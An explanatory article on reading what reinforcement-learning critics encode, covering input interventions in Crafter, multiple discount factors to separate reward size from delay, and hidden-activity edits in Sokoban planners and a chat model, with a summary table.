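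A critic with its own hidden layers may be a better starting point. *Studying The Interplay Between The Actor And Critic Representations In Reinforcement Learning* reports that separate critics specialise in information about value and how the environment changes.

Temporal Policy Decomposition trains its explainers as separate networks, using what happens to the taxi and not the taxi agent's own value estimates. The explainers therefore describe the policy and its environment. If two agents followed the same policy, their explanations would be identical, even if one agent had accurate values and the other had values that were far too high. A separately trained network is still useful as an independent check on a critic's value.

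### Changing the input instead

Another approach is to keep the original critic and change its input. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, using a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft where the agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe while leaving the rest of the state unchanged. In 95.61 per cent of the states tested, the value was highest when both were present, so the critic had learned more than a simple link between diamonds and reward.

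A single value also helped to explain why the agent ended 69 per cent of its episodes by walking into lava. Just before it did so, the value was negative in about 72 per cent of cases, and the agent's food, water or energy was almost always low. Losing health brought small penalties, whereas lava ended the episode without one. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava.

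The method shows which features affect the value, but not whether they make a reward larger, likelier or earlier. Adding a second value head with a different discount factor would help distinguish an earlier reward from a larger or likelier one. Doubling the size or chance of a single reward doubles its value at every discount factor. Moving the reward from step 10 to step 2 multiplies its value by 2.32 at γ = 0.9 but by only 1.08 at γ = 0.99.

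### Inside the critic

A critic's output merges size and delay, but its hidden layers may represent them separately. A network could compute 0.81 by estimating a reward of 2.323 and a delay of 10 steps and combining them at the end. It could also learn to associate 0.81 directly with the appearance of the state. Training on a single value corrects only the output, so it does not require either method.

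An intervention could test whether the critic combines separate estimates of size and delay. It would use one state that leads to a reward of 1 at step 2 and another that leads to a reward of 2.323 at step 10, both worth 0.81 at γ = 0.9. The experimenter would swap the hidden activity that seems to represent delay between the two states. If the critic does combine separate estimates, its values should change to 1.88 for the larger reward and 0.35 for the smaller one. If they stay at 0.81, the critic does not use that activity to represent delay.

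No published study appears to have run this test on a critic. The closest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that a trained network stores its planned route in groups of hidden units called path channels. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold later moves. Editing the channels for box and player movements changed the next action as intended in 88.1 per cent of cases, so the network uses them.

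Taufeeque and colleagues think the value head probably just counts the squares on the stored route. If so, the hidden layers separate early moves from late ones, and the output merges them into one number. However, the channels store moves, not rewards, discounted reward or the length of the plan.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind of network, shows why the intervention matters. Most of its probes could predict future events from the hidden activity, but editing that activity with them had little effect on the agent's actions.

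Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied how a chat model chooses between sooner and later payoffs. Its hidden layers arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. Just before the model began its reply, this ordering collapsed into a preference for either the short or the long term. The hidden layers therefore contained details about time that the final choice did not preserve. In a related test with investments, the size of the payoff had almost no effect on the model's choices, so we can't tell from these results whether the model represents size and delay separately.

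The table gives the smallest readout that can answer each of several questions about an agent. When a readout needs more than one discount factor, the heads must share a policy.

| Question | Smallest readout that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which action does a value-based agent prefer? | One value per action |
| Does the critic's value depend on a particular object? | One value, with and without the object |
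| How large and how late is a single certain reward? | Values at two discount factors |
| Would another discount factor favour a different first action, if later behaviour stayed the same? | One value per action at that discount factor |
| Is the expected reward spread over several steps, if there are no penalties? | Values at three discount factors |
| At which of the next 40 steps does the agent expect a reward? | A list of 40 expected rewards |
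| Is a reward likely or merely large? | Probabilities of events with known rewards |
| Does the critic expect a reward at the wrong time? | The critic's own list, compared with rewards in sampled episodes |
| When will the policy actually earn rewards? | Forecasts from a separately trained network |
| Does the critic use separate estimates of size and delay? | One value, before and after a change to its hidden activity |
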